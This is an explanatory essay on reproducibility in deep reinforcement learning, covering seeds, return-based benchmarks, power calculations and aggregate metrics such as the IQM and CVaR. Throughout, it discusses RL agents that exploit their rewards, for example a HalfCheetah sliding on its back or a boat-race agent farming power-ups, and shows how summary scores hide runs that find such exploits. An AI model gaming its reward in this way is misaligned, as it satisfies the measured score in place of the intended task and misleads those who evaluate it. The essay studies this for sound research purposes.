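# Why research on deep reinforcement learning reproducibility measured returns and not strategies

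## What a training run produces and what papers record

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Researchers have used it to train agents that play Go and Atari games and that control robots, mostly in simulation. Chance affects training at many points, so running the same code twice can produce two agents that score and behave differently. Research on reproducibility examines how much a published result depends on that chance.

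### The basic terms

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the field, describes a loop between an agent (the program that learns) and an environment (the world it acts in). At every step the agent receives an observation of the environment and chooses an action. The environment then changes and gives back a number, the reward. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

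HalfCheetah, one of the most common test cases, is a simulated two-legged robot that runs in a vertical plane, so it can move only forward or backward. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, *Half Cheetah*, the policy controls the thigh, shin and foot joints of the back and front legs. An action is therefore six numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each joint. An observation is 17 numbers, of which eight give the body's height and angles and nine give velocities. By default, it does not include the distance covered so far.

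The reward at each step is the forward speed minus a control cost, which is 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. A step lasts 0.05 seconds of simulated time. An episode, also called a trajectory or rollout, always lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds, even if the robot lands on its back. The return is the sum of the rewards in the episode. Many algorithms use a discounted sum during training, in which later rewards count for less, but the scores below are plain sums.

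Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the environment and in the policy's choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) defines reinforcement learning as the study of how an agent can learn a policy that maximizes expected cumulative reward. Under this definition, how a policy moves matters only through its effect on reward.

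A run is one complete training of an agent from scratch with a fixed algorithm, network size and other settings. The seed is the number that initializes the run's random number generators. These typically supply the network's first weights, the small variations in the robot's starting pose and the random actions through which the agent explores. In the code for *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018), one integer determines the seeds of all the parallel worker processes and their copies of the environment. "Five seeds" in a paper usually means five runs with the same settings but different seeds. Repeating a run exactly requires the same simulator version as well as the same seed. The Farama Foundation warns that the simulator's behavior changes slightly between versions because the order of floating-point operations changes.

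A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and rewards on which researchers compare algorithms. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) released one for tasks whose actions are continuous quantities, such as torques. They included reference implementations to make experiments easier to reproduce and to encourage other researchers to adopt the benchmark. HalfCheetah and similar tasks run on the MuJoCo physics simulator, and the papers of 2017 and 2018 mostly used the versions in the OpenAI Gym library. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes the library that now provides these tasks through a standard interface.

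### Four simulated bodies and their rewards

Four of these bodies recur in the literature on reproducibility, and their rewards differ in a way that affects how to interpret a score. The weights given here are from the current versions of the environments (v5). The 2017 and 2018 papers used v1, but the survival bonuses they mention match the current ones.

- The HalfCheetah earns its forward speed minus the control cost, with no bonus for staying upright.
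- The Hopper, a torso on a single leg, earns a survival bonus of 1 at every step plus its forward speed, minus a small control cost, and Farama Foundation's *Hopper* specifies that the episode ends when it falls.
- The Swimmer, a chain of three links in a viscous fluid, earns its forward speed minus a very small control cost; Farama Foundation's *Swimmer* lists no survival bonus and no early end.
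- The Humanoid, a three-dimensional figure with arms and legs, earns a survival bonus of 5 at every step plus 1.25 times its forward speed, minus costs for torque and for hard contacts, and by the rules in Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* the episode ends when the height of its torso leaves the range from 1 to 2 meters.

A survival bonus roughly guarantees a minimum return to any policy that can keep its balance. Mania and colleagues point out that a Humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps receives 5,000 minus a small penalty for torques, and somewhat more than 5,000 if it topples forward at the end. Earlier papers had measured how fast an algorithm learns the Humanoid task by the time it takes to reach a return of 2,500 or, in another case, 5,280. Standing still for half an episode is enough to reach the lower threshold. Mania and colleagues doubted that either threshold meant much for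 locomotion and used 6,000 instead. With the bonus in place, their own method kept finding policies that stood still for the whole episode, so they subtracted the bonus from the reward during training and put it back for the evaluation.

A motionless policy earns about 1,000 with the Hopper and about zero with the HalfCheetah and the Swimmer. A return of 1,000 can therefore mean fifty meters of progress for one body and none for another.

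### From an episode to a cell in a table

One episode of a trained HalfCheetah policy produces 1,000 observations of 17 numbers each and 1,000 actions of six numbers each, or 23,000 numbers in all. These include the height and angle of the body and the angle of every joint, so anyone who has them can redraw the movement and see whether the robot ran on its feet.

The first reduction turns each step into a reward. Two things enter the formula, the distance the body moved along the ground and the size of the torques. Posture does not. The second reduction adds up the 1,000 rewards, and here some arithmetic shows how little survives. The forward speed at a step is the displacement divided by 0.05 seconds. When one adds up all the displacements, every intermediate position cancels, which leaves

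return = 20 × (final position − starting position) − total control cost,

with positions in meters. A return of 5,000 thus means that the robot covered at least 250 meters in 50 seconds. A robot that sprinted and then lay still gets the same forward term as one that jogged steadily to the same place. The control cost separates policies a little further, but with torques between −1 and 1 it cannot exceed 600 for the episode.

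The return from a single episode depends partly on the starting pose, so researchers run several episodes and average the returns. Mania and colleagues averaged 100 rollouts for each policy. Henderson and colleagues ran 10 full episodes at each evaluation of DDPG, one of the four algorithms they tested, which required changing the existing code. That code evaluated only part of an episode after each round of training, so one full episode stretched over several different policies. The average doesn't show how much returns vary between episodes. A policy that scores 3,000 in all ten episodes has the same average as one that scores 3,300 in nine and 300 in the tenth, although the second evidently goes wrong from some starting poses.

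Evaluating the agent repeatedly during training gives a learning curve, which plots average return against the number of training steps. The curve of a single run shows when its return rose, and a sudden jump can hint that the agent found a new way of moving. Papers usually plot the mean of several runs, with a shaded band for the error. If one run in five jumps by 2,000, the mean curve rises by 400, and a reader can't tell that from a modest improvement in all five.

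The last step produces the results table. For their main tables, Henderson and colleagues trained each run for 2 million steps, took the returns of the last 100 episodes, and reported the mean and standard error over five runs. For HalfCheetah and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used training algorithm) with the default network, they reported 2201 ± 323. Those two numbers come from 500 episodes, which contain 11.5 million measurements of position, velocity and torque, or 23,000 per episode.

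Even the five returns can't be recovered from this cell. If the standard error is the usual one (the standard deviation of the five run averages divided by the square root of five), four runs at 1,878 and one at 3,493 would produce exactly this cell, and so would four runs at 2,524 and one at 909. Five evenly spread returns could also produce it. Both sets of numbers are invented, and the real runs may look like neither.

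Papers also differ in which quantity they put in a table cell. Some report the highest average return a run reached during training. When Henderson and colleagues reran TRPO, an older relative of PPO, on HalfCheetah with a public codebase, the average was 3,576 and the maximum was 5,197.

### What a return can hide

A strategy is the kind of behavior a trained policy shows, described in words or by measured features such as torso angle. One HalfCheetah can run upright while another slides along on its back. Irpan (2018), in the essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, shows a HalfCheetah that slides on its back and guesses that the policy first learned to fall forward because this earned more reward than standing still. It then learned to backflip, because a single burst of force while falling forward produced a backflip and slightly more reward. Once the robot was regularly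 landing on its back, learning to push itself along in that position was probably easier than learning to get up and run.

Irpan's guess describes how training could reach a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a better one exists. Standing still is probably another local optimum for the bodies that receive a survival bonus. Henderson and colleagues describe a third case, in which a Swimmer curls up and flails instead of swimming properly and still reaches a return of about 130.

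An exploit is a strategy that earns return by a route the designers did not intend. The best-known example is a boat-racing game in which the agent repeatedly collected power-ups because they brought more points than finishing the race. Irpan uses the narrower term "reward hacking", which to him implies a clever solution that earns more than the intended one. He considers it the exception and poor local optima much more common, and he puts the sliding HalfCheetah under local optima. Under the wider definition, which sets no minimum score, sliding on the back is an exploit because the designers wanted a running gait, and it can also be a local optimum. Exploits are harder to find from scores because they may score above the intended behavior, below it or level with it. An exploit-finding run is one whose final policy uses an exploit when other runs of the same configuration do not.

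A failed run ends near the return of an untrained agent. Irpan shows one on Reacher, a task in which a two-segment arm should touch a target. The initial weights happened to produce extreme torques, the arm began to spin, and training never stopped the spin. Some failures can be identified quite well from returns. When Henderson and colleagues gave PPO a larger policy network, its average return on the Hopper was 61, against 2,790 with the default network. The Hopper earns a bonus of 1 per step, so a return of 61 most likely means that it fell within a few dozen steps.

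Most returns are less informative than that. The four HalfCheetah runs in this table are invented, and their returns follow from the formula above.

| Run | Distance in 50 seconds | Control cost | Return | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 m | 200 | 2,800 | Runs upright |
| B | 145 m | 100 | 2,800 | Slides on its back |
| C | 260 m | 400 | 4,800 | Runs upright |
| D | 2 m | 100 | −60 | Twitches on the spot (failed run) |

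A and C run the same way, though C is faster, and B uses a different strategy. A reader who saw only the returns would instead group A with B and set C apart. Only D would be grouped the same way by return and by strategy.

The critiques of how the field reports its results date from 2017 to 2021. Islam, Henderson and two co-authors raised the problem in a 2017 workshop paper. Later that year, Henderson and colleagues found that two sets of five runs, identical except for their seeds, gave significantly different learning curves. In March 2018, Mania and colleagues reported results over 100 seeds for each task. Proposals up to 2021 called for more runs, confidence intervals and steadier aggregate scores such as the interquartile mean, the mean of the middle half of the scores. Nearly all of this work described a run by its return, so runs A and B would have counted as a successful replication.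 The question is why researchers studying the differences between runs measured them in returns, and how much anyone can still learn from those returns about the strategies behind them, especially exploits.

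## How many seeds a comparison needs

When two algorithms differ in average return over a few runs each, the difference may come from the seeds rather than the algorithms. After the 2017 seed experiment, researchers worked out in 2018 and 2019 how many runs a fair comparison needs.

### Ten runs in two groups

In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) examined whether changing only the seed could make a standard algorithm look significantly worse. They asked because several public codebases included routines that search for the best seed. They trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with the same tuned settings and a different seed each time, divided the runs into two groups of five, and plotted each group's average learning curve. The two curves looked as if they came from different algorithms.

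A two-sample t-test calculates t by dividing the difference between two averages by its standard error. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if both groups came from the same distribution. The authors reported t = −9.0916 and p = 0.0016 for HalfCheetah, and t = 2.2243 and p = 0.1825 for Hopper. The Hopper result is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. A later paper by Henderson and colleagues, which shares three authors with the earlier one, reported the same HalfCheetah figures, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same experiment.

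Both papers describe the figures as an average t-test across the entire training distribution. A single test of five numbers against five with t = −9.09 would give a p-value of about 0.00002, not 0.0016. The researchers most likely ran a test at many points along the learning curves and averaged the t-values and the p-values separately, though neither paper describes the calculation. The result therefore concerns the whole course of training, and the final returns of the two groups may have differed less clearly.

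There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five. Islam and colleagues write that they grouped the runs randomly, and the supplement to the later paper also describes a random division. Neither paper reports the other 125 splits, so the experiment shows that five seeds can mislead, but not how often. Any one split, even the most lopsided, has a probability of 1 in 126, or about 0.008, so 0.0016 can't be the true chance of getting this gap by shuffling these ten runs.

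Neither paper reports whether the robots moved differently in the high-scoring runs than in the low-scoring ones. Henderson and colleagues watched video replays of the Swimmer, but they give only returns for these ten runs.

Islam and colleagues recommended averaging more than five runs and left the exact number to further research. The papers that Henderson and colleagues surveyed usually used three to nine runs, and some authors averaged only their best two, three or five. Henderson and colleagues also named no number. They suggested raising every return in a sample by 25%, checking by simulation how often a test would detect the increase, and treating the sample as too small if the test rarely did.

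### Two kinds of error

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, turned this suggestion into a procedure. They treated an algorithm's performance as a random variable and each run as one sample of it. In their HalfCheetah experiments, each sample was the average return over the last 100 evaluation episodes of a run.

A comparison of two algorithms can produce a false positive (type-I error), which is a claim that they differ when they don't, or a false negative (type-II error), which is a failure to detect a real difference. Researchers set the accepted rate of false positives in advance, usually at 5%. The rate of false negatives then depends on the size of the real difference, the spread between runs and the number of runs. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference, and the conventional target is 80%.

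For the comparison itself the authors examined two tests. Welch's t-test is a version of the t-test for algorithms whose runs vary by different amounts. With N runs of each algorithm it computes

t = (average 1 − average 2) / √(s₁²/N + s₂²/N),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of returns. The bootstrap test works by resampling. One draws N returns with replacement from the first set and N from the second, records the difference between their averages, and repeats this at least a thousand times. If the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero, the test counts the difference as significant.

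The first example in the paper compares an implementation of DDPG with itself on HalfCheetah, using five seeds for each set of runs. Welch's test gave p = 0.031, and the bootstrap interval ran from 259 to 1,564, so both tests wrongly found a difference.

To measure how often this happens, the authors in effect repeated the seed-splitting experiment many times, each time drawing two random groups from 42 runs of one DDPG variant. With groups of five, the bootstrap test gave a false positive in about 10% of the draws and Welch's test in slightly more than 5%. The bootstrap fails because five returns represent the full distribution poorly, and any kind of run missing from the five is also missing from every resample. The authors advised against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs, and in a later paper they raised that minimum to 50.

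They suspected that Welch's test gave wrong results because their returns did not follow a bell curve. They noted that a histogram of the runs "seems to reveal a bimodal distribution". They treated the two peaks as a possible violation of the test's assumptions and did not examine whether the runs in one peak behaved differently from those in the other.

### From a difference to a number of runs

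A short formula gives the number of runs to a good approximation. Suppose both algorithms have the same standard deviation s between runs, and their true averages differ by d. With n runs of each, the difference between the observed averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). To count as significant at the 5% level, it must exceed 1.96 standard errors, a number called z_a. To exceed that line 80% of the time, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, a number called z_b. Setting d equal to (z_a + z_b) × s√(2/n) and solving for n gives

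n = 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / d², or about 15.7 × s²/d² runs per algorithm.

If the difference is as large as the standard deviation, each algorithm needs 16 runs. Halving the difference quadruples the number to about 63. In the table cell from Henderson and colleagues discussed earlier, PPO scored 2201 ± 323 over five runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 722. Detecting a 25% improvement over that score would take about 27 runs per algorithm, and detecting a 10% improvement would take about 169.

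Colas and colleagues used a slightly more exact version based on the t-distribution, with a one-sided test. They compared adding exploratory noise to DDPG's actions with adding it to its network weights. A pilot study of five runs each gave averages of 3,523 and 4,905 and standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. They calculated that Welch's test would miss a difference of that size 51% of the time with five runs each and 19% of the time with ten. They then ran ten of each and found a significant difference (p = 0.0037).

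The weak point of the calculation is s, which the researcher has to estimate from a pilot study. Small samples underestimate it on average, sometimes by a lot. In one of the authors' simulations, the comparison needed 17 runs, but a five-run pilot that underestimated s by 40% gave an answer of seven. They recommended a pilot of at least 20 runs, more than most papers used for their main results, and then running the comparison with more runs than the calculation calls for.

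### Skewed returns and returns with two peaks

The formula assumes that returns roughly follow a bell curve. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer tested what happens when returns don't. They simulated thousands of comparisons with normal, skewed (log-normal) and bimodal (an even mixture of two bell curves) distributions. They also trained two newer algorithms, SAC and TD3, 192 times each on HalfCheetah and drew samples from the returns from those runs.

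Of the six tests they compared, the ordinary t-test and Welch's version were the most robust, with Welch's slightly better. When one distribution was skewed, both tests gave false positives up to about 10% of the time, regardless of the number of runs. When one was bimodal, the false positive rate was slightly too high, but only with fewer than ten runs. They therefore recommended Welch's test with a stricter significance threshold, such as 1%.

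Rank-based tests, such as the Mann-Whitney test, did badly whenever the two distributions differed in shape, although textbooks often recommend them for data that aren't normal. When a skewed distribution was compared with a symmetric one, adding runs raised the false positive rate, because the skewed distribution places more and more runs at the very top of the ranking as the sample grows. With two bimodal distributions of unequal spread, the rank tests exceeded 10% false positives at every sample size.

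The power of Welch's test barely depended on the shape of the distributions. The table compares the formula with the 2019 guide's simulated results for distributions with equal spread.

| True difference | Runs by the formula | Runs simulated | Power, normal | Power, bimodal | Power, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s | 4 | 5 | 77% | 78% | 81% |
| s | 16 | 20 | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| s/2 | 63 | 50 | 69% | 69% | 72% |
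| s/2 | 63 | 100 | 94% | 94% | 94% |

This helps someone who wants to know which algorithm scores higher on average. It also means that a researcher can follow the recommended procedure on returns with two separate peaks without asking what the peaks are. The guide by Colas and colleagues does more to preserve unusual runs when it suggests plotting every learning curve, along with the mean or median, for comparisons with fewer than about ten seeds.

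### Where the differences come from

A seed usually controls several random processes. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) separated them in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote a fully deterministic version of deep Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the future reward of each action, and applied it to the Atari game Breakout. Five runs with everything fixed gave identical scores throughout training. They then let one source of randomness vary at a time, again with five runs per source, and evaluated each agent on 100 episodes.

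| What varied between runs | Average final score | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0% |
| Which past experiences the network trained on | 132.8 | 6.7% |
| Rounding in the graphics processor | 126.5 | 12.4% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 16.9% |
| Random events in the game | 29.0 | 37.7% |
| Initial network weights | 108.6 | 43.6% |

The row for rounding is the most surprising, because every run used the same seed. The graphics processor can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the last digits. Eventually this leads one agent to choose a different action, after which it sees different things and learns from different data. Because of this "cascading effect", as Nagarajan and colleagues call it, using the same seed does not guarantee the same result.

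With five runs per group, the order of the rows is uncertain, so the authors could not establish that initial weights matter more than exploration. The group with random events played a harder version of the game, so its percentage isn't directly comparable with the others. The authors again measured the spread of scores. In one group, a single network's best score was over 200, which inflated the spread, and they discuss this outlier as an example of the danger of reporting best scores.

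However, deterministic training also lets a researcher repeat an unusual run exactly and investigate it. Nagarajan and colleagues found that exact repetition requires the same hardware and software, since their code gave different learning curves on two machines. In *GzDRL* (2026), a robotics simulation framework, the learning curves of five PPO runs with the same seed coincided on a hovering task, while those of five runs with different seeds spread widely.

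### Seed counts in 2025 and 2026

In simulated control, some researchers now run more seeds and report how the extra seeds change the results. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and found that three were not enough to rank the methods reliably. The average width of the confidence interval fell from about 90% at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five. On two tasks the interval was wider at 20 seeds than at three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones. The benchmark's main results use ten seeds. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, puts the number needed to identify the best algorithm reliably at hundreds to thousands of seeds per algorithm and task.

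Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning typically use fewer seeds. Each run starts from an existing model, which writes answers to problems and earns reward for correct ones. When researchers repeat a run at all, they commonly use three seeds. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a large study of how results improve with computing power, used three independent runs of its main recipe to estimate the variance. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) used two seeds for its standard run and one for its comparison of learning rates. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) trained each configuration once and warns that its confidence intervals do not cover variation between training runs.

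Three seeds can be enough. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a modified GRPO beat the original by about two percentage points with each of three seeds, while the standard deviation between seeds was about half a point. The formula gives one run per method for these numbers, but neither the formula nor a standard deviation from three runs is reliable with so few runs. The spread may be small partly because the runs start from the same trained model. In *WinDOM* (2026), three GRPO runs started from identical weights, which ruled out the source of variation that had the largest effect in Breakout. The seed affected only the choice and order of training examples and the sampling of answers, and the runs' accuracies were within 0.9 points of each other.

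Other results are less reassuring. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares another modified GRPO with the original on competition mathematics. With the main experiment's seed, the new method solved 1.0 percentage point more problems on a single attempt, but with the other two seeds it solved 0.1 and 0.5 points fewer. When allowed 256 attempts, it solved more problems than the original with all three seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of one fine-tuning configuration produced two scores near 76 and one of 68.7. The researchers interpreted the low score as an occasional failure rather than ordinary variation, and estimated that they would need 11 to 40 seeds per configuration to confirm their own effects.

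Seeds also affect the test scores of a finished language model, because it samples its answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points on small mathematics benchmarks. One of those benchmarks has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by about three points. Averaging repeated tests reduces this noise but doesn't show how a second training run would have turned out.

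### One number per run

Suppose two algorithms each produce ten HalfCheetah runs with the same ten returns. The cheetah runs upright in all ten of the first algorithm's runs, but slides on its back in four of the second's. Welch's test gives t = 0, and the bootstrap interval includes zero. The effect size in the power formula is also zero, so adding more runs with the same pattern would not reveal the difference in movement. These calculations use only the returns, to determine whether two averages differ.

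Henderson and colleagues also tried the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions and can detect a second peak that leaves the average unchanged. Colas and colleagues advised against it in both papers because it can't show which algorithm is better. Their advice makes sense for ranking algorithms, but this was the only test discussed that was sensitive to the shape of the return distribution. Even so, it would find no difference in the example above, where the returns match exactly.

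The formulas for choosing the number of seeds would work equally well for a measurement other than return. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, with three seeds per setting, and recorded how the programs failed as well as how many were correct. At the larger model size, the success rate was nearly the same with the most strictly filtered set of tests (61.7%) as with all the tests (61.6%), but the strict filter consistently produced more programs that exceeded their time or memory limits.

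Researchers can also score each run as a yes or no. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares agents with and without memory, includes whether a run learned the task at all as one of its measures. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of successful runs takes 93 seeds, and a difference of 5 points takes 369, even with runs paired by seed. Researchers could score exploits the same way, giving a run 1 if it finds the exploit and 0 if it doesn't. By the formula above, distinguishing an algorithm that finds an exploit in 20% of its runs from one that finds it in 30% would take about 290 runs of each.

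## How scores are combined, and what happens to an unusual run

Most benchmarks contain many tasks, and researchers usually want a single ranking of algorithms across all of them. So they combine scores across the runs on each task, and again across tasks. Three papers published between 2019 and 2021 proposed better ways to do this, and their formulas determine how much an unusual run affects the result.

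In a hypothetical example, an algorithm trains ten times on one game. Nine runs score 1, and the tenth finds an exploit and scores 10. The mean is 1.9, which none of the runs scored, and the sample standard deviation is about 2.8. A reader who saw "1.9 ± 2.8" would know that the runs differed a lot, but not that nine of them had the same score.

### Spread and worst cases

In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) set out to measure how dependable an algorithm is, separately from its average score. They considered variation over time within a run, between runs, and between repeated episodes of one finished policy. For each, they measured dispersion (the width of the distribution) and risk (how severe the bad cases are).

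Chan and colleagues measured dispersion between runs with the interquartile range, the 75th percentile of the scores minus the 25th. They computed it at points along the learning curves, after smoothing out short-term fluctuations. For the final scores in the example, it is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for ten identical runs. They preferred it to the standard deviation because extreme values hardly affect it. They also noted that the distribution of scores during training often has two peaks, one near the starting level and one near the final level, which they gave as a reason to use statistics that don't assume a bell curve. Those peaks are stages of learning, so they don't imply two strategies.

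For risk they borrowed a measure from finance, the conditional value at risk (CVaR):

CVaR(α) = the expected value of X, given that X is at or below its α-quantile.

For risk between runs, X is a run's final performance, so the CVaR is the average of the worst runs. With ten runs and α = 5%, it is the score of the worst run. In the example that score is 1, and it would still be 1 if the exploit had earned 1,000. The paper defines risk as "the heaviness and extent of the lower tail of the distribution", so the measure covers only the low end. An exploit that scored worse than the intended behavior would lower the CVaR. If the tenth run had scored 0, for example, the CVaR would have dropped from 1 to 0.

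This choice suits the people Chan and colleagues had in mind, who deploy reinforcement learning in real applications where a bad run can be costly or dangerous. To them, an unusually high return doesn't look like a danger. The software is less one-sided than the paper. Hugging Face's *RL Reliability*, the documentation for a version of their code, lists an "upper" CVaR across runs next to the lower one, with α set to 5% by default. In the example the upper version gives 10, so a researcher who looked at it would notice the run that found the exploit.

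The researchers tested their measures on 30 runs of each of five algorithms on simulated robots. SAC and TD3 had similar median performance during training, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. To summarize several tasks, the researchers ranked the algorithms on each task and averaged the ranks. Ranking discards the size of any difference, so even if a measure had reflected the score of 10, it would have contributed only a rank to the average.

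### Many games on one scale

Scores in different Atari games aren't comparable, since one game may award points in ones and another in thousands. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, followed the usual practice of rescaling them:

normalized score = (agent's score − random agent's score) / (average human's score − random agent's score).

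Scores are scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and an average human gets 1. The exploit-finding run in the example scored 10.

Papers had typically averaged the runs on each game and then reported the mean or median of these averages. A few games can dominate the mean. In a set of 55 games, two algorithms scored above 50 on James Bond, on a scale where human level is 1. A single score of 50 adds about 0.9 to the mean, almost as much as playing all 55 games at human level. The median, by contrast, could stay the same even if an algorithm scored zero on nearly half the games.

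Agarwal and colleagues studied how much such summaries depend on chance. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows an agent only 100,000 training steps per game, or two to three hours of play. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs. Agarwal's team trained five published algorithms 100 times on each game, which gave 2,600 scores per algorithm. Each score was a run's average return over 100 episodes after training. The team then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from this collection to see which results a paper with few runs might have reported.

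The median became reasonably stable only with 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. Even with 100 runs, two repetitions of the same experiment could give medians 20% apart. The median was also biased when there were few runs. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the one with 100 runs by 0.03, about a third of SPR's advantage over a competitor.

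Some differences in results came from which scores researchers chose to report. The paper that introduced the algorithm CURL reported the best of ten evaluations during training, which keeps a run's highest score, however unusual, and discards the rest. When Agarwal and colleagues scored the older algorithm DER in the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result.

The study's 18,200 runs, which included a variant of one algorithm and some extra runs for checking, took roughly 2,400 to 3,600 days of computing on a graphics processor. Few groups could do that much computing, so the researchers looked for methods that work with three to ten runs per task and released them as a software library called rliable.

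One of them is the stratified bootstrap, which extends the bootstrap described earlier from one task to many. For each game, it draws N runs with replacement from that game's N runs, then calculates the aggregate score over all games. The paper uses 50,000 repetitions, and the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. *RLiable* (Agarwal, 2021), a plain-language account of the paper, explains that three runs on each of 26 games supply 78 scores for this purpose. With three runs per game, even the stratified intervals were too narrow. Five to ten runs per game gave trustworthy intervals for aggregate scores, whereas an interval for one game's mean needed at least 20 to 30.

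### Four summaries of the same ten runs

Agarwal and colleagues recommended four ways to summarize the scores. In the formulas below, M is the number of tasks and N is the number of runs per task.

The interquartile mean (IQM) is the average of the middle half of all M × N scores. With ten runs on one game, a quarter is 2.5 runs, so the IQM drops the two lowest and two highest scores and gives the next score at each end half weight. In the example, the remaining scores are all 1, so the IQM is 1. "Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" prefers the IQM to the median because it varies less from sample to sample. For SPR, going from three runs to 100 changed the expected median by 0.05 and the expected IQM by 0.006.

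The optimality gap measures how far scores fall short of a target γ, usually 1. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which sets the target at an expert's performance, writes it as

optimality gap = the average of max(γ − x, 0) over all scores x.

A score above the target counts the same as a score on it. No run in the example falls below the target of 1, so the gap is 0. Agarwal and colleagues recommend this measure when improvement beyond the target matters little, such as when the aim is human-level play.

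The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of algorithm X beats a run of algorithm Y on a randomly chosen task. On one task, with N runs of X and K runs of Y, it is

P(X > Y) = (number of pairs that X wins + half the number of ties) / (N × K),

and the result for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. Against a rival whose ten runs all score 1, the example algorithm wins 10 of the 100 pairs and ties 90, which gives 0.55. An exploit worth 1.1 would also give 0.55, because the size of a win doesn't enter the formula. On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games, the authors found that several published improvements were only 50% to 70% likely by this measure.

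A performance profile is a curve. For each score τ, it shows the share of runs that exceed τ:

F(τ) = (number of scores greater than τ) / (M × N).

In the example, the curve is at 1 for τ below 1, at 0.1 from there up to 10, and at 0 afterwards. This shows that one run in ten differed from the rest and that it scored 10.

The table extends the example to three and five exploit-finding runs. For contrast, its last column replaces the exploit-finding run with a failed run that scores 0.

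| Measure | One run at 10 | Three runs at 10 | Five runs at 10 | One run at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Standard deviation | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Median of the runs | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 |
| IQM | 1 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Average of the worst runs (CVaR, 5%) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Optimality gap at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Probability of improvement over ten runs at 1 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
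| Share of runs above 1 (one point of the profile) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The CVaR and the optimality gap reflect the failed run but not the exploit-finding ones, even when half the runs use the exploit. The IQM leaves out up to two unusual runs in ten at either end. From the third onward, it averages unusual scores with ordinary ones, and an IQM of 1.9 looks like a modest improvement although no run scored near 1.9. The mean in the original example, with a single exploit-finding run, is also 1.9, so the same number can come from two quite different sets of runs.

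With so few runs, the IQM also depends on how the software handles the half run. According to its documentation, the trimmed-mean function in SciPy, a scientific library for Python, rounds the number of dropped values down, so it would remove two runs from each end instead of 2.5 and give an IQM of 2.5 for the three-exploit case. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* defines the IQM as the average of all scores from the first quartile to the third, including ties. If the third quartile is the smallest score that at least 75% of the runs are at or below, it equals 10 here, so no run is dropped and the IQM equals the mean, 3.7.

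Confidence intervals don't show that one of the ten runs found an exploit. If we resample the runs with replacement, about 35% of the resamples (0.9^10) contain no exploit-finding run, and about 7% contain three or more. The 95% interval is 1 to 3.7 for the mean and 1 to 1.9 for the IQM. Someone who saw only these intervals would probably conclude that the algorithm's scores vary smoothly within each range.

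Agarwal and colleagues wanted measures that resist outliers. This makes sense for comparing algorithms, because one lucky run in ten shouldn't decide which algorithm other people adopt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests agents on modified Atari games, gives the usual justification that a few runs with unusually high scores inflate the mean, so it overstates what the agent typically achieves.

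They also recommended showing profiles alongside the IQM, because tables of mean scores give an "incomplete picture for multimodal and heavy-tailed distributions". As evidence, they plotted DER's 100 scores on each of the 26 games. Most of the histograms were lopsided or had long tails, and the one for Hero had several peaks. They used the histograms to argue for showing whole distributions of scores, and didn't examine how the agents in Hero's different peaks played.

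### Twenty-six games in one curve

A profile for a whole benchmark pools the runs from all its games. With ten runs on each of 26 games, one exploit-finding run moves the curve by 1/260, or about 0.4 percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues list it as an advantage that no single extreme run can move the curve by more than 1/(M × N), where M is the number of games and N is the number of runs per game. A step of that size is narrower than most lines on a printed chart. The confidence band would also include zero there, because a third of the resamples leave the run out.

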